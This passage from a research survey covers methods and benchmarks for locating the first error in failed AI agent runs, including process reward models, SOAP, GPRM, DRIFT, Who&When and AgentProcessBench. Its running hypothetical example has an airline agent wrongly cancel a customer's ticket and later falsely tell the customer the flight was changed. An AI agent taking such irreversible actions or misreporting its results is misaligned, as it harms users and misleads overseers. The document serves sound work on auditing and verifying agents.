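| 9 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.10 | none | 0 | 0.10 |

Step 8 has the highest base score, but the correction changes the answer to step 5. This result depends heavily on the attention pattern. If step 8 drew mainly on step 7, as a retry easily might, step 7 would reach 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 1.18 and be chosen instead. The correction can therefore also raise the score of a symptom that is followed by more symptoms.

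#### How accurate it is

Using Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP located 47.6% of the errors in the short Who&When logs and 34.5% in the long ones. The best prompted method with the same model, ErrorProbe, located 39.7% and 21.8%, and took about six seconds per log, while SOAP took less than one. Two trained methods did worse. OAT, which learns what successful runs look like, reached 16.7% and 10.1%. The method from *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on labelled failures, reached 15.9% and 13.3%. It reads the log in both directions, so later steps can influence an earlier step's score. SOAP's researchers replaced this method's text encoder with their own model, so it might do better with the original.

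Passing evidence backwards explains only part of SOAP's lead. On short logs it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%, compared with 40.7% for a plain penalty on late steps. On long logs the gain was only from 33.3% to 34.5%, and with a second model, accuracy on these logs was highest when no evidence was passed back. So most of SOAP's accuracy on long logs comes from a score computed from the prefix alone, even though the method was designed to use later evidence.

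SOAP also uses step labels. The researchers used labelled errors in a fifth of the trajectories to choose the band, γ and other settings. This was a better use of the labels than training a probe directly on them, which reached only 43.9% and 20.7%.

Stronger models have largely caught up with SOAP. With GPT-5, ErrorProbe reached 49.2% on short logs, though only 16.1% on long ones, and the newest models that Zheng and colleagues prompted score in roughly the same range as SOAP on both sets. The comparison is loose because the test splits may differ, and because each of SOAP's test splits has 29 long logs, so a single log changes the long-log score by 3.4 points. SOAP's clearer advantage now is that it runs quickly on a small open model.

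#### A statistical version with healthy runs

*Error Trace Regression*, a method presented at ICML 2026, also looks for unusual steps, but it compares them with healthy trajectories. Each step gets an anomaly score that measures how far it departs from those trajectories. A regression then estimates the probability that the run is already bound to fail, given the step's position and anomaly score. The researchers prove that, if their assumptions hold, the estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the data grow.

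On ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of research questions called GAIA, the method identified root-cause steps with a sensitivity of 0.81, against 0.47 for scores based on the model's step probabilities and 0.23 for evaluation of the final outcome. Sensitivity is the share of true causes that a method flags. It doesn't account for false alarms, so 0.81 can't be compared with SOAP's localization accuracy. The final-outcome baseline is also weak, since evaluating the outcome doesn't identify any step.

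Successful runs may not be the best reference. When SOAP built its reference from an unrelated collection of tool-using runs, failed runs gave 42.9% on short logs and successful runs gave 38.1%. There was no difference on long logs.

### GPRM: a reward model that sees the later steps

GPRM puts the later steps directly into a PRM's input. To judge step i, the model receives

X_i = (Q, H_i, s_i, F_i)

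where Q is the task, H_i the earlier steps with the model's own verdict on each, s_i the step itself and F_i everything after it. The model writes out four checks and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, which joins the history for the next step. For step 5 of the flight change, the checks could come out like this:

| Check | Question | Result for step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Look back | Does the step agree with earlier steps? | No, it contradicts the fare rule from step 2 |
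| Look ahead | Do later steps make reasonable use of it? | No, steps 7 and 9 depend on a credit that doesn't exist |
| Self-check | Is the step sound in itself? | No, the conclusion doesn't follow |
| Goal | Does the step still serve the task? | Yes, the plan still aims at a Thursday flight |

Without the later steps, the verifier located the first error in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. With the later steps, it put the error in the wrong place in 15.7% of cases. The researchers attribute this drop largely to the verifier no longer flagging detours as errors.

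They also removed parts of the input from the 4-billion-parameter version and measured its F1 on ProcessBench:

| What the verifier sees besides the task and the steps so far | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 57.0 |
| Its earlier verdicts | 56.3 |
| The later steps | 61.1 |
| Both | 72.3 |

The earlier verdicts helped only in combination with the later steps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. *GPRM* describes the compared models as identical in training. If they were all trained on the full input, withholding part of it during evaluation would hurt their performance more than training them without that part.

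The benefit of hindsight looks more modest when GPRM is compared with other PRMs. After its full training, the small GPRM averaged 74.3 on ProcessBench, the same score its researchers list for GenPRM, a larger verifier that doesn't see later steps. A 14-billion-parameter GPRM reached 75.8. In mathematics, carefully checking the prefix can apparently make up for much of the missing hindsight.

#### From mathematics to agent logs

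GPRM was trained only on mathematics. A 235-billion-parameter teacher model inserted errors into 80,000 solutions, carried their effects through the later steps and wrote the four checks. The second training stage used reinforcement learning on hard cases from PRM800K. Because PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake, the researchers had the teacher continue each faulty solution and kept only the continuations with a wrong final answer. That stage therefore included no examples of a solver recovering from an error, which agents quite often do.

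Even so, GPRM transferred well to agents. On AgentErrorBench, a collection of failed agent runs, the 14-billion-parameter model located the earliest critical error in 54.0% of cases and the smaller model in 47.0%. AgentDebug, a diagnostic procedure for agents, reached 45.0% using GPT-4.1, and prompting GPT-4.1 directly reached 28.0%. The larger GPRM beat AgentDebug by 9 to 11 points in each of the three environments. This is good evidence that reading with hindsight also works for agents, although AgentDebug might improve with a newer model too. The researchers left it to later work to test whether the located steps help an agent finish its task.

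#### The price during a run

In a finished trajectory, the later steps already exist, so the verifier only has to read them. Reading them added 9.6% to the tokens used per problem and about five seconds to the time. Choosing among eight complete solutions used 15.9% more tokens.

GPRM requires much more computation when it guides a solution as it is being written. At each step, the solver proposes eight candidates and must continue each one to the end of the solution before GPRM can judge that step. This increased tokens by 71.7% and time by 42%, but it also raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 48.6 to 55.0. Continuations in mathematics are only text, but the airline's agent would have to carry out every candidate plan, and outside a simulator, carrying out the plan to cancel would destroy the ticket.

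### Following a claim through the log

Wang and colleagues look for unsupported beliefs instead of suspicious steps. They study deep-research agents, which answer difficult questions by searching for and comparing evidence. They divide each log into spans, which are stretches of work with one purpose, such as a search or a check. Their method, DRIFT, gives different jobs to several language-model auditors:

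1. A "Claim Keeper" reads the whole log and keeps a ledger of the agent's claims. For each one it records where the agent introduced it, where the agent first relied on it, and which later spans use it again.
2. A "Support Seeker" checks whether the log supports each important claim directly, weakly or not at all, or contradicts it. Specialist auditors examine particular kinds of claim, such as calculations.
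3. A "Dependency Tracer" follows the doubtful claims and marks the spans that commit to them, reuse them or put them in the answer.

In the flight change, the ledger would contain the claim that the customer keeps the fare as credit. The fare rule from step 2 contradicts this claim, but the agent introduces it in step 5, acts on it in step 6 and uses it again in steps 7 and 9. The fruitless search in step 4 produces no error, because a claim counts as an error only once the agent commits to it, and the agent never relied on a waiver. If the agent had only noted in step 5 that there might be a credit, DRIFT should place the first error at the cancellation.

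To test the method, Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs. Two language models proposed error spans, and seven human experts spent more than 300 hours each checking them against the log. The researchers chose 1,000 of the runs with errors for a benchmark called TELBench, with an average of 12 spans per run. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall over all error spans, and the last two columns give the percentage of runs in which the method found the first error.

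| Model | F1, prompted | F1, DRIFT | First error, prompted | First error, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

Running the same models inside the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code gave much smaller gains and sometimes lowered the scores, so DRIFT's improvement doesn't come only from using an agent as the auditor. Still, DRIFT misses the first error in at least three runs out of four, and on the 400 harder runs it found only 7% to 12%. F1 gives credit for every span that reuses a bad claim, and there may be several, but a harness needs the span where the claim began. The benchmark also suits the method, because Wang and colleagues kept only errors that a reader can verify from the log itself.

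*SIRCA* (2026) starts from a user's complaint and builds a graph of the steps that could have led to the reported problem. A language model then assesses whether proposed repairs to those steps would have prevented it. This resembles the test for a decisive error, but relies on the model's judgment instead of a new run. The result depends a good deal on the complaint. A complaint about having no ticket should lead the search to step 5, but one about being told that the flight was changed might lead it to the false report in step 10.

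### Too late for the cancelled ticket

Researchers who score prefixes reply that a diagnosis made after the trajectory ends can't prevent the error. By the time any of these methods is applied to the flight-change log, the customer has lost the fare. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) turns the trajectory so far into a graph and predicts whether the proposed action is an error before the harness executes it. Its researchers prove that this can work better than treating the trajectory as a plain sequence, assuming the parts of the graph closely connected to the action contain everything relevant. For the cancellation in step 6, those parts would have to include the fare rule from step 2.

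The flight change supports the reply, since the rule was already on record when the agent misread it. The coding run with the wrong folder is harder for a prefix scorer because the record showed no sign of failure at step 2. A verifier that can inspect the environment, such as DataPRM, could have checked which folder the agent was in. Inspection can replace some hindsight, but only if the verifier runs the relevant check.

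Hindsight can also make a sensible step look wrong. Suppose the agent had read the rule correctly, but the last seat on Thursday was sold while it searched for a waiver in step 4. Someone who knows the ending might call the search a mistake, although it was reasonable to try. That judgment might help with a retry on the same flight, where speed matters, but it would be a poor label for training a PRM to judge other searches.

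The harness could request a diagnosis before the trajectory ends, at the first error message in step 7, when the verifier already has a symptom to trace back to step 5. That would prevent the false report to the customer in step 10, but not the cancellation, which went through in step 6.

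## Is there one first error to find?

Measuring localization accuracy assumes that a failed trajectory contains one step that a good verifier should identify. Researchers define that step in at least four ways: the earliest wrong step, the earliest wrong step that the agent never corrected, the decisive error, and the best step to return to. In the original flight change, all four are step 5, but in a slightly different run they are not all the same step.

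### One log, four answers

In this hypothetical run, another customer with the same kind of ticket wants to fly on Thursday instead of Tuesday. A program will check only whether the customer ends up with a Thursday booking.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the reservation | Tuesday flight; date change costs $75; no value after cancellation |
| 2 | Searches for Wednesday flights by mistake | List of Wednesday flights |
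| 3 | Notices the wrong day and searches again | A Thursday flight with free seats |
| 4 | Writes the fee in the case notes as $57 | "Note saved" |
| 5 | Searches the help pages for how to change a date | An outdated page: cancelled tickets become credit |
| 6 | Follows the page and cancels the booking | "Cancellation confirmed" |
| 7 | Tries to book Thursday with the credit | Error: no credit on file |
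| 8 | Tells the customer that the change failed | Conversation closes |

The earliest wrong step is step 2, which the agent corrects one turn later. The earliest wrong step that it never corrects is step 4, though the wrong fee in the notes doesn't affect the booking. The decisive error is step 6, because the customer would have lost the ticket even if the agent had searched the right day the first time and copied the fee correctly.

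Finding the best step to return to requires testing retries from different steps. Suppose that in a simulator the agent succeeds in 2 of 10 retries from just before step 6, where the outdated page is still in its context. From just before step 5, it succeeds in 7 of 10 because it often goes directly to the change form. Going back further doesn't improve the success rate. The harness should then return to just before step 5, even though the search at that step was reasonable.

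Papers also define the "decisive step" differently. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) defines it as the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. In the original flight change example, that is the cancellation at step 6, whereas under the definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues it is step 5. Yet the test data in *CoEvo-RSI* include Who&When, whose labels follow the definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues.

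Their definition is also open to interpretation, because someone has to decide what happens after the corrected step. If the agent makes no further mistakes, correcting step 2 saves the ticket, and the decisive error is always the first error. If later steps change only where they depend on the correction, the decisive error is step 6. A third option is to let the real agent continue, as *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does in the definition it uses for its error-finding model. Success after the correction is then a matter of chance, so the definition needs a threshold for the probability of success.

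### What the experts marked in Who&When

The agents in Who&When were all built on GPT-4o. In 126 of the 184 failed runs, a program had assembled the team for the task, and the other 58 used a fixed, hand-designed team. Experts read each log and recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and their reasons. They had to imagine the corrected run because nobody executed it. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues first tested language models on these logs, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of runs, but the best method for identifying the exact step was right in only 14.2%.

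Some of those misses may be defensible, because each run has only one accepted step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree by having three of them independently read 289 failed runs and mark every step that contributed to the failure. This took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, a reader who expects the agents to search the web first will object if they start with code, while another reader will accept it.

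The data from In et al. don't quite establish their conclusion that failures have no single correct attribution. The experts could mark any number of steps, and nobody asked them to identify the earliest or the decisive one. A strict expert and a lenient one could therefore disagree about many steps and still agree on which one caused the failure.

Jin and colleagues put the narrower question to models instead of people. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the root-cause step in 1,496 naturally occurring failures. The models' valid answers were unanimous in 766 runs, about half, and two of the three models agreed in another 346. People settled the remaining 384. So disagreement is common even when the question allows only one answer, although some of it must come from model errors.

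In and colleagues also argue that language models are better at this task than their Who&When scores suggest. They ran each model several times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared the result with the experts' ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by the hand-designed team and 0.79 on runs by automatically assembled teams, clearly better than the 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. But this measure gives credit for getting several contested steps roughly in order, while a harness has to choose one checkpoint, so the low exact-match scores remain a practical problem.

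Some failed runs may contain no agent error. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates agAgents' failures from task defects on a software engineering benchmark, and human annotators agreed closely on these attributions (kappa 0.929). Deciding whether the agent was at fault seems much easier than finding the step where it went wrong. It is also worth doing first, because any step label on a run with a broken task is wrong.

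### Who&When Pro and errors made to order

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the argument over labels by creating the errors. It contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video. The procedure starts from a successful run and replays it exactly up to a chosen step. According to Xu and Gao (2026) in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, an instruction added to the agent's prompt then makes it commit an error at that step, and the agent carries on normally afterwards. The run enters the benchmark only if it now fails.

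The label therefore comes from an intervention, not from someone's reading of the log. The exact replay also matters. *AgenTracer* also uses injected errors, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) relays the objection that its procedure regenerates the whole run, so the part before the injection can differ from the original.

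The drawback is that the resulting failures are rather simple. The original run succeeded, so any earlier mistake in it was harmless or the agent repaired it. The filter drops every run that still succeeds, so the agent never fully recovered from the injected error in the runs that remain. In most of these runs, one mistake is the first serious error, the decisive error and the natural place to return to. The benchmark can test whether a verifier finds such a mistake, but it provides little evidence about how the verifier would perform on logs like the one above.

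The filter can also accept a harmless injection. If an agent succeeds in 70% of continuations from some point, an instruction that changes nothing important would still be followed by failure 30% of the time, and the benchmark would record the instruction as the cause. Resuming the same prefix several times without the instruction would show how often this happens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that neither *Who&When Pro* nor the similar methods they examined report how closely restored runs match the originals.

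#### Traces of the injection

Xu and Gao found that the injected steps can be easy to recognize by their wording rather than by the mistake they contain. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies that scored each step separately. In runs by ALFAgent, which plays the household game ALFWorld, the classifier picked the injected step in all 311 cases. In 3,276 runs by another agent system, smolagents, it picked the injected step 95.2% of the time from the agent's reasoning alone. GPT-4.1, given the whole logs, picked the injected step in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs.

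Another flaw in ALFAgent's logs was that the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injection, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right in 310 of 311 runs. Small models trained on these labels reached 99.7% to 100% accuracy, but they lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points.

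Some steps, though, are recognizable because they state a mistake plainly. In one run, the agent declares that a book "has been accounted for" when it hasn't found the book, and a careful reader might well suspect that sentence without seeing the rest. Xu and Gao say that their tests cannot separate plainly stated mistakes from traces of the injection.

The AFTraj benchmark allows a more direct comparison because it contains both kinds of failure. The figures are the percentage of first errors that each method located exactly.

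| Method | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Classifier trained on a model's hidden states | 77.8 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1 | 54.5 |

The trained classifiers did far better on injected errors than on natural ones, while the prompted models showed no consistent difference. Part of the classifiers' gap may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in the test was injected. Among the 68 failures on general agent tasks, their gaps shrank to 12.5 and 8.5 points, too small to be sure of with so few runs. Still, in a larger sample of such tasks, the wording of a turn helped identify injected errors but not natural ones. The main danger is therefore training a verifier on injected errors and assuming it will work on an agent's own errors.

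### The same method on both sets

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested their method, *DeFA*, on natural and injected failures, using the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, for both. DeFA first links each tool request in a log to its result, and later steps to the earlier information they use. It then lists suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what happened to it in later steps. Finally, the model compares these candidates, judging whether a correct action was possible at each point and would have led to success. Like the experts who labeled Who&When, it makes this judgment without running the corrected version.

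In one Who&When run, a web agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, an assistant overlooked one of the films at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA followed the links between these steps back and chose step 16, because the ranking was correct. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates but withheld the links between them from the final comparison, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

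On 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, DeFA reached 80.3%. The two sets differ in many ways besides disputed human labels, so the difference of almost 28 points may not be due to the labels. The rates for random guessing come from Jin and colleagues.

| | Who&When | Who&When Pro, text |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 184 | 6,257 |
| Source of the error | The agents themselves | Injection |
| Length | At most 10 turns in the short part, 52 on average in the long part | 5.9 steps on average, 31 at most |
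| Agents | Always a team | A single agent in 72% of runs |
| Accepted answers | One step | Sometimes several |
| Random guess | 16.4% short, 5.8% long | 25.7% |
| DeFA, exact step | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| One plain request to GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 69.7% |

Run length accounts for much of the gap. DeFA located 45.8% of the errors in Who&When runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% in runs of 33 to 130 steps, which implies roughly 62% in runs shorter than 11 steps. It located 67.6% in Who&When Pro runs of six to eight steps, so the gap at similar lengths is about six points, not 28. The groups are small, and longer runs give annotators more mistakes to disagree about, so some of the apparent effect of length could come from the labels.

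Other differences favour the newer set. Xu and Gao found that a rule choosing either the last step or the one before it, depending on the agent system, is right in 51.4% of the newer set's text runs. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

The gap for plain prompting is larger but less dependable. Using the same procedure with three other models, Jin and colleagues got 21% to 33% on their own selection from *Who&When Pro*, compared with the 69.7% in the table. On Who&When, many of the wrong answers were one step off. Counting these as correct raises the score for the plain request to GLM-5.2 from 17.9% to 46.7%. In a team, one agent may give a bad instruction and the next carry it out, and choosing which of those two turns is the first error can be somewhat arbitrary.

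The two headline scores therefore don't show that bad labels are the main obstacle. A fairer test would inject errors into runs as long and messy as the natural failures, and have people label both kinds of run without knowing which ones had injected errors.

### Labels for reasoning that corrects itself

For the first two targets, the earliest wrong step and the earliest one that stays wrong, the remedy is better labelling. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) develops labels for long mathematical reasoning, in which a model often reconsiders, and right steps alternate with wrong ones. A PRM can't learn what a successful correction looks like from labels that stop at the first error or treat everything after it as wrong.

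They add the concepts of error propagation, where steps build on an earlier mistake, and error cessation, where the model corrects itself and reasons soundly again. A language model applied these labels to produce 1.7 million training samples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM outperformed other open PRMs at guiding a search, choosing among complete solutions and judging steps. Training on these labels was also more data-efficient than training on rollout labels.

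In the twelve-step run described earlier, such labels would mark steps 4 to 6 as wrong, steps 7 to 9 as right, and step 10 as the start of a new error. A harness could then ignore the first error and return to step 10. In the eight-step log above, the same rule gives step 4, the wrong fee in the notes, because the agent never corrects it. An uncorrected mistake usually invalidates a proof, but an agent can leave a wrong note uncorrected and still finish its task. These labels can show whether a mistake remains uncorrected, but we need other evidence to tell whether it affects the outcome.

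### When many small errors add up

Some failures may have no single cause worth looking for. Suppose a task takes 24 turns without mistakes, the limit is 30, and each small mistake adds three turns. With three mistakes the agent needs 33 turns and fails. Correcting any one would bring the total down to 30, so under the definition all three are decisive and the earliest is the one to find, although it did no more harm than the others. With four mistakes the agent needs 36 turns. Correcting one still leaves 33, so the run has no decisive error.

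It is unclear how often real runs look like this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss HORIZON, a study in which a language model sorted more than 3,100 failed runs into seven categories, one of them "History Error Accumulation". The model assigned that label after reading the finished log, and nobody removed the accumulated errors to see whether the agent would succeed without them. The records may not always allow a judgment. In a review of 500 failed runs for *PrefixGuard* (2026), AI reviewers found 147 impossible to assess. The reviewers could mark several problems in the same run, and they did not count a problem as the cause if the agent had recovered from it.

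ChainSWE, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe, provides experimental evidence by having coding agents fix several bugs in the same project, one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one came with a correct version of the earlier code, and 36.5% when they had to build on inherited code. The damage that agents leave behind clearly matters, but the drop could equally come from one bad repair or from many slightly bad ones.

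There is also evidence that a single mistake can cause a failure. Rahman and colleagues found that most faulty actions are consequences of earlier mistakes, so a log with ten wrong steps may contain only three or four independent mistakes, and perhaps just one that mattered. The accumulation view is plausible for tasks with a tight limit on turns or money, because every detour uses up some of what is available. It is less convincing for the cancelled ticket, where one action destroyed the only thing the agent needed.

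### An experiment to settle it

Answering the question requires natural failures, several independent labellers and reruns, all on the same trajectories. Researchers could collect failed runs in a simulator whose state the harness can restore. For each run, at least three experts would separately identify all four targets and write down the correct action for every step they marked as wrong. The harness would then restore the state before each of these steps and let the agent continue, say 30 times with the correct action and 30 times with the original one. It would also run continuations with all the marked steps corrected together, and others in which the agent chooses freely from each checkpoint, to find the best checkpoint to return to.

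With 30 continuations in each condition, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 60% has a standard error of about 12 points, so large effects would be detectable. If correcting one step usually recovers most of what correcting all of them does, there is a single decisive error, and the experts' labels show whether people can find it. If single corrections do little but the joint correction does a lot, the failure built up from several mistakes. If the reruns clearly identify one step but the experts disagree, the problem is in the labelling.

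Restoring a run exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed the differences. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem, so the experiment also needs to compare unaltered reruns with the original.

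Researchers must correct the environment as well as the log. If they rewrote step 6 of the log to say that the agent had changed the date, but left the booking cancelled, they would be testing how the agent copes with a false history. Few studies have come close to a test that corrects both. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. By the higher of the two counts, only three papers restored a run partway through and let the same agent continue.

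## How accurately first errors are found, and what length does to it

Tests of verifiers compare their answers with human labels, because almost nobody reruns failed trajectories to identify the faulty step. By that measure, the best verifiers find most first errors in short mathematical solutions but still miss most first errors in long agent runs.

### ProcessBench scores since 2024

ProcessBench, from December 2024, set the pattern for these tests. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH), and had twelve open models write solutions. Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the earliest error in each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more read it until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed,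 and kept 3,400. The solutions average only five to nine steps, and fewer than one in ten has 15 or more.

A verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none, and it is scored by the F1 defined earlier. The first PRMs trained on rollout labels did badly. Math-Shepherd's averaged 31.5, and two others trained similarly got 28.4 and 26.6. The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 56.5, and GPT-4o reached 61.9 with only a prompt. One explanation for the rollout-trained PRMs' low scores is that a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Rollout labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems.

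The best score in 2024 was 87.9, by OpenAI's o1-mini, and several strong results from 2026 are still below it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct, 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 85.2 for the paper's own small verifier. A survey, *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), lists scores that average 86.3 for FlexiVe, a 14-billion-parameter verifier. The newer general models surprisingly do worse than o1-mini, perhaps because of how the researchers ran them, since o1-mini reasons at length before answering and "instruct" models usually don't. Some of the remaining errors may also be in the labels, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

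### AgentProcessBench

The closest equivalent for agents is AgentProcessBench, from March 2026. Fan and colleagues had five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempt the same 200 tasks, which gave 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 labelled steps. The tasks are split equally among HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (web research), BFCL (sequences of tool calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service).

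The labels are the same as in the flight-change table, and the rule that a mistake spreads to the steps that depend on it also applies. A step gets 0 if a valid web address returns an error page, and −1 if the agent repeats a failed action unchanged.

Two experts labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They could see official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, which may have led both experts to the same labels. Fan and colleagues had another group label 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps, so any such influence was probably modest.

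Fan and colleagues then prompted 20 models to label every step. The models read the whole trajectory but were instructed to judge each step only by the information the agent had at the time. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Step accuracy | Localization accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
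| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

The spreading rule helps explain the gap between the two columns, because a verifier can detect all the consequences of a mistake and still miss the mistake itself.

Other tests show a similar gap between judging steps and finding the first error. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, GPT-5 judged 86.6% of steps correctly in synthetic chains of 7 to 10 steps but found only 57.5% of the first errors. Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% and 82.5%. On Hard2Verify, another test of step checking, the survey lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three points apart on single steps (86.5 and 83.4) but 18 points apart on identifying the error (70.6 and 52.5). Step accuracy and localization accuracy have a correlation of 0.90 across the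 20 models on AgentProcessBench. But step accuracy is a poor guide to which of two strong verifiers will find the error.

#### Mistakes in both directions

Fan and colleagues examined the errors of Gemini 3 Flash and of the best open model, Qwen3-30B. Both labelled too many steps as right, Qwen more so. Neutral steps were the hardest for both models, which usually mislabelled them as right. The value of a search often becomes clear only later, when the agent uses the result or doesn't.

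Confusing neutral with right does not affect the search for the first error, because neither label would stop it. The bias towards "right" matters when the step is wrong, because the predicted error then comes too late. Fan and colleagues also describe false alarms, in which models overinterpreted or invented a rule and then rejected a step that was fine.

#### Where the first errors fall

In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors occur at step 1, often because the agent formats a tool call wrongly or has no workable plan for its search. In τ²-Bench, the first error usually comes later, when the agent breaks a policy or misunderstands a new request from the customer. A verifier for customer service therefore has to accept more correct steps before it reaches the error.

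The next table gives scores by task family. The average lengths combine Fan and colleagues' figures for successful and failed runs.

| Task family | Average steps | Successful runs | Gemini, steps | Gemini, first error | Llama 3.3 70B, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3.6 | 64% | 75.8 | 70.4 | 60.0 |
| GAIA | 6.5 | 33% | 79.7 | 65.2 | 30.8 |
| BFCL | 10.4 | 41% | 81.8 | 64.0 | 30.8 |
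| τ²-Bench | 14.2 | 50% | 83.4 | 63.6 | 46.8 |

As the runs get longer, Gemini's step accuracy rises while its localization accuracy falls. Other models show a less regular pattern. Kimi K2.5, for example, did better on τ²-Bench than on GAIA or BFCL.

### Credit for finding nothing

AgentProcessBench also gives credit for a correct "no error" answer, so a verifier that never reports an error would be right on every error-free trajectory.

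The 472 successful runs give an estimate of how many trajectories contain no error. Some of these runs do contain mistakes, since the published averages imply about 270 steps labeled "wrong" among them. If each affected run has two or three such steps, then 90 to 140 successful runs contain an error and roughly 330 to 380 are clean. A few failed runs may also have no wrong step. A verifier that always predicts "no error" would therefore score about 35% to 40%.

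Several of the weaker models do little better than that. Llama 3.3 70B averages 42.1%, and its scores by task family roughly follow the share of successful runs in each, as they would if it seldom reported an error.

Gemini's 65.8, the best score, also includes credit for passing clean trajectories. If 40% of the trajectories are clean and Gemini passes 90% of those, they contribute 36 points. The other 29.8 points would come from the 60% that contain an error, so Gemini would find the first error in about half of them.

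#### The longest quarter

Fan and colleagues also scored the longest quarter of the trajectories in each family. Step accuracy dropped by 3.8 to 13.5 points and localization accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash stayed relatively stable with thinking on, but its accuracy fell a lot without it.

Part of this drop probably comes from the mix of trajectories. On GAIA, failing agents tend to keep searching, so most long runs are failures. About 59 GAIA runs, close to a quarter of the total, have at least eight steps. Only about seven of these succeeded, compared with a third of all GAIA runs, so "no error" is the right answer much less often on long runs. Long runs also fail more often on HotpotQA and τ²-Bench, but less often on BFCL.

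If we use success as a rough proxy for being error-free, a verifier that never reports an error would lose about ten points on the longest quarter of trajectories, averaged over the four families. That is almost as much as the smallest drop Fan and colleagues found. Length may therefore affect how well verifiers find actual errors less than their figures suggest. Scores on faulty trajectories alone would measure this effect more clearly.

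### Why length hurts

Some loss is unavoidable for a verifier that judges one step after another and reports the first one it rejects. Let f be the chance of a false alarm on a correct step. If the judgments are independent, the verifier passes an error-free trajectory of T steps with probability

(1 − f)^T

If false alarms are independent across steps, a process reward model with a 2% false-alarm rate per step passes 82% of error-free trajectories with 10 steps, 36% of those with 50 steps and 2% of those with 200 steps. To pass 90% of the 50-step trajectories, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per step.

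In a faulty trajectory, the verifier has to pass every step before the error and then reject the right one. If the first error is at step k and the verifier catches it with probability d, the chance of an exact hit is

(1 − f)^(k−1) × d

Changing the threshold trades false alarms against misses. The table compares two hypothetical settings of the same verifier. The strict one has a 2% false-alarm rate and catches 80% of errors, while the lax one has a 0.5% rate and catches 60%.

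| First error at step | Strict threshold | Lax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 59% |
| 25 | 49% | 53% |
| 50 | 30% | 47% |
| 100 | 11% | 37% |

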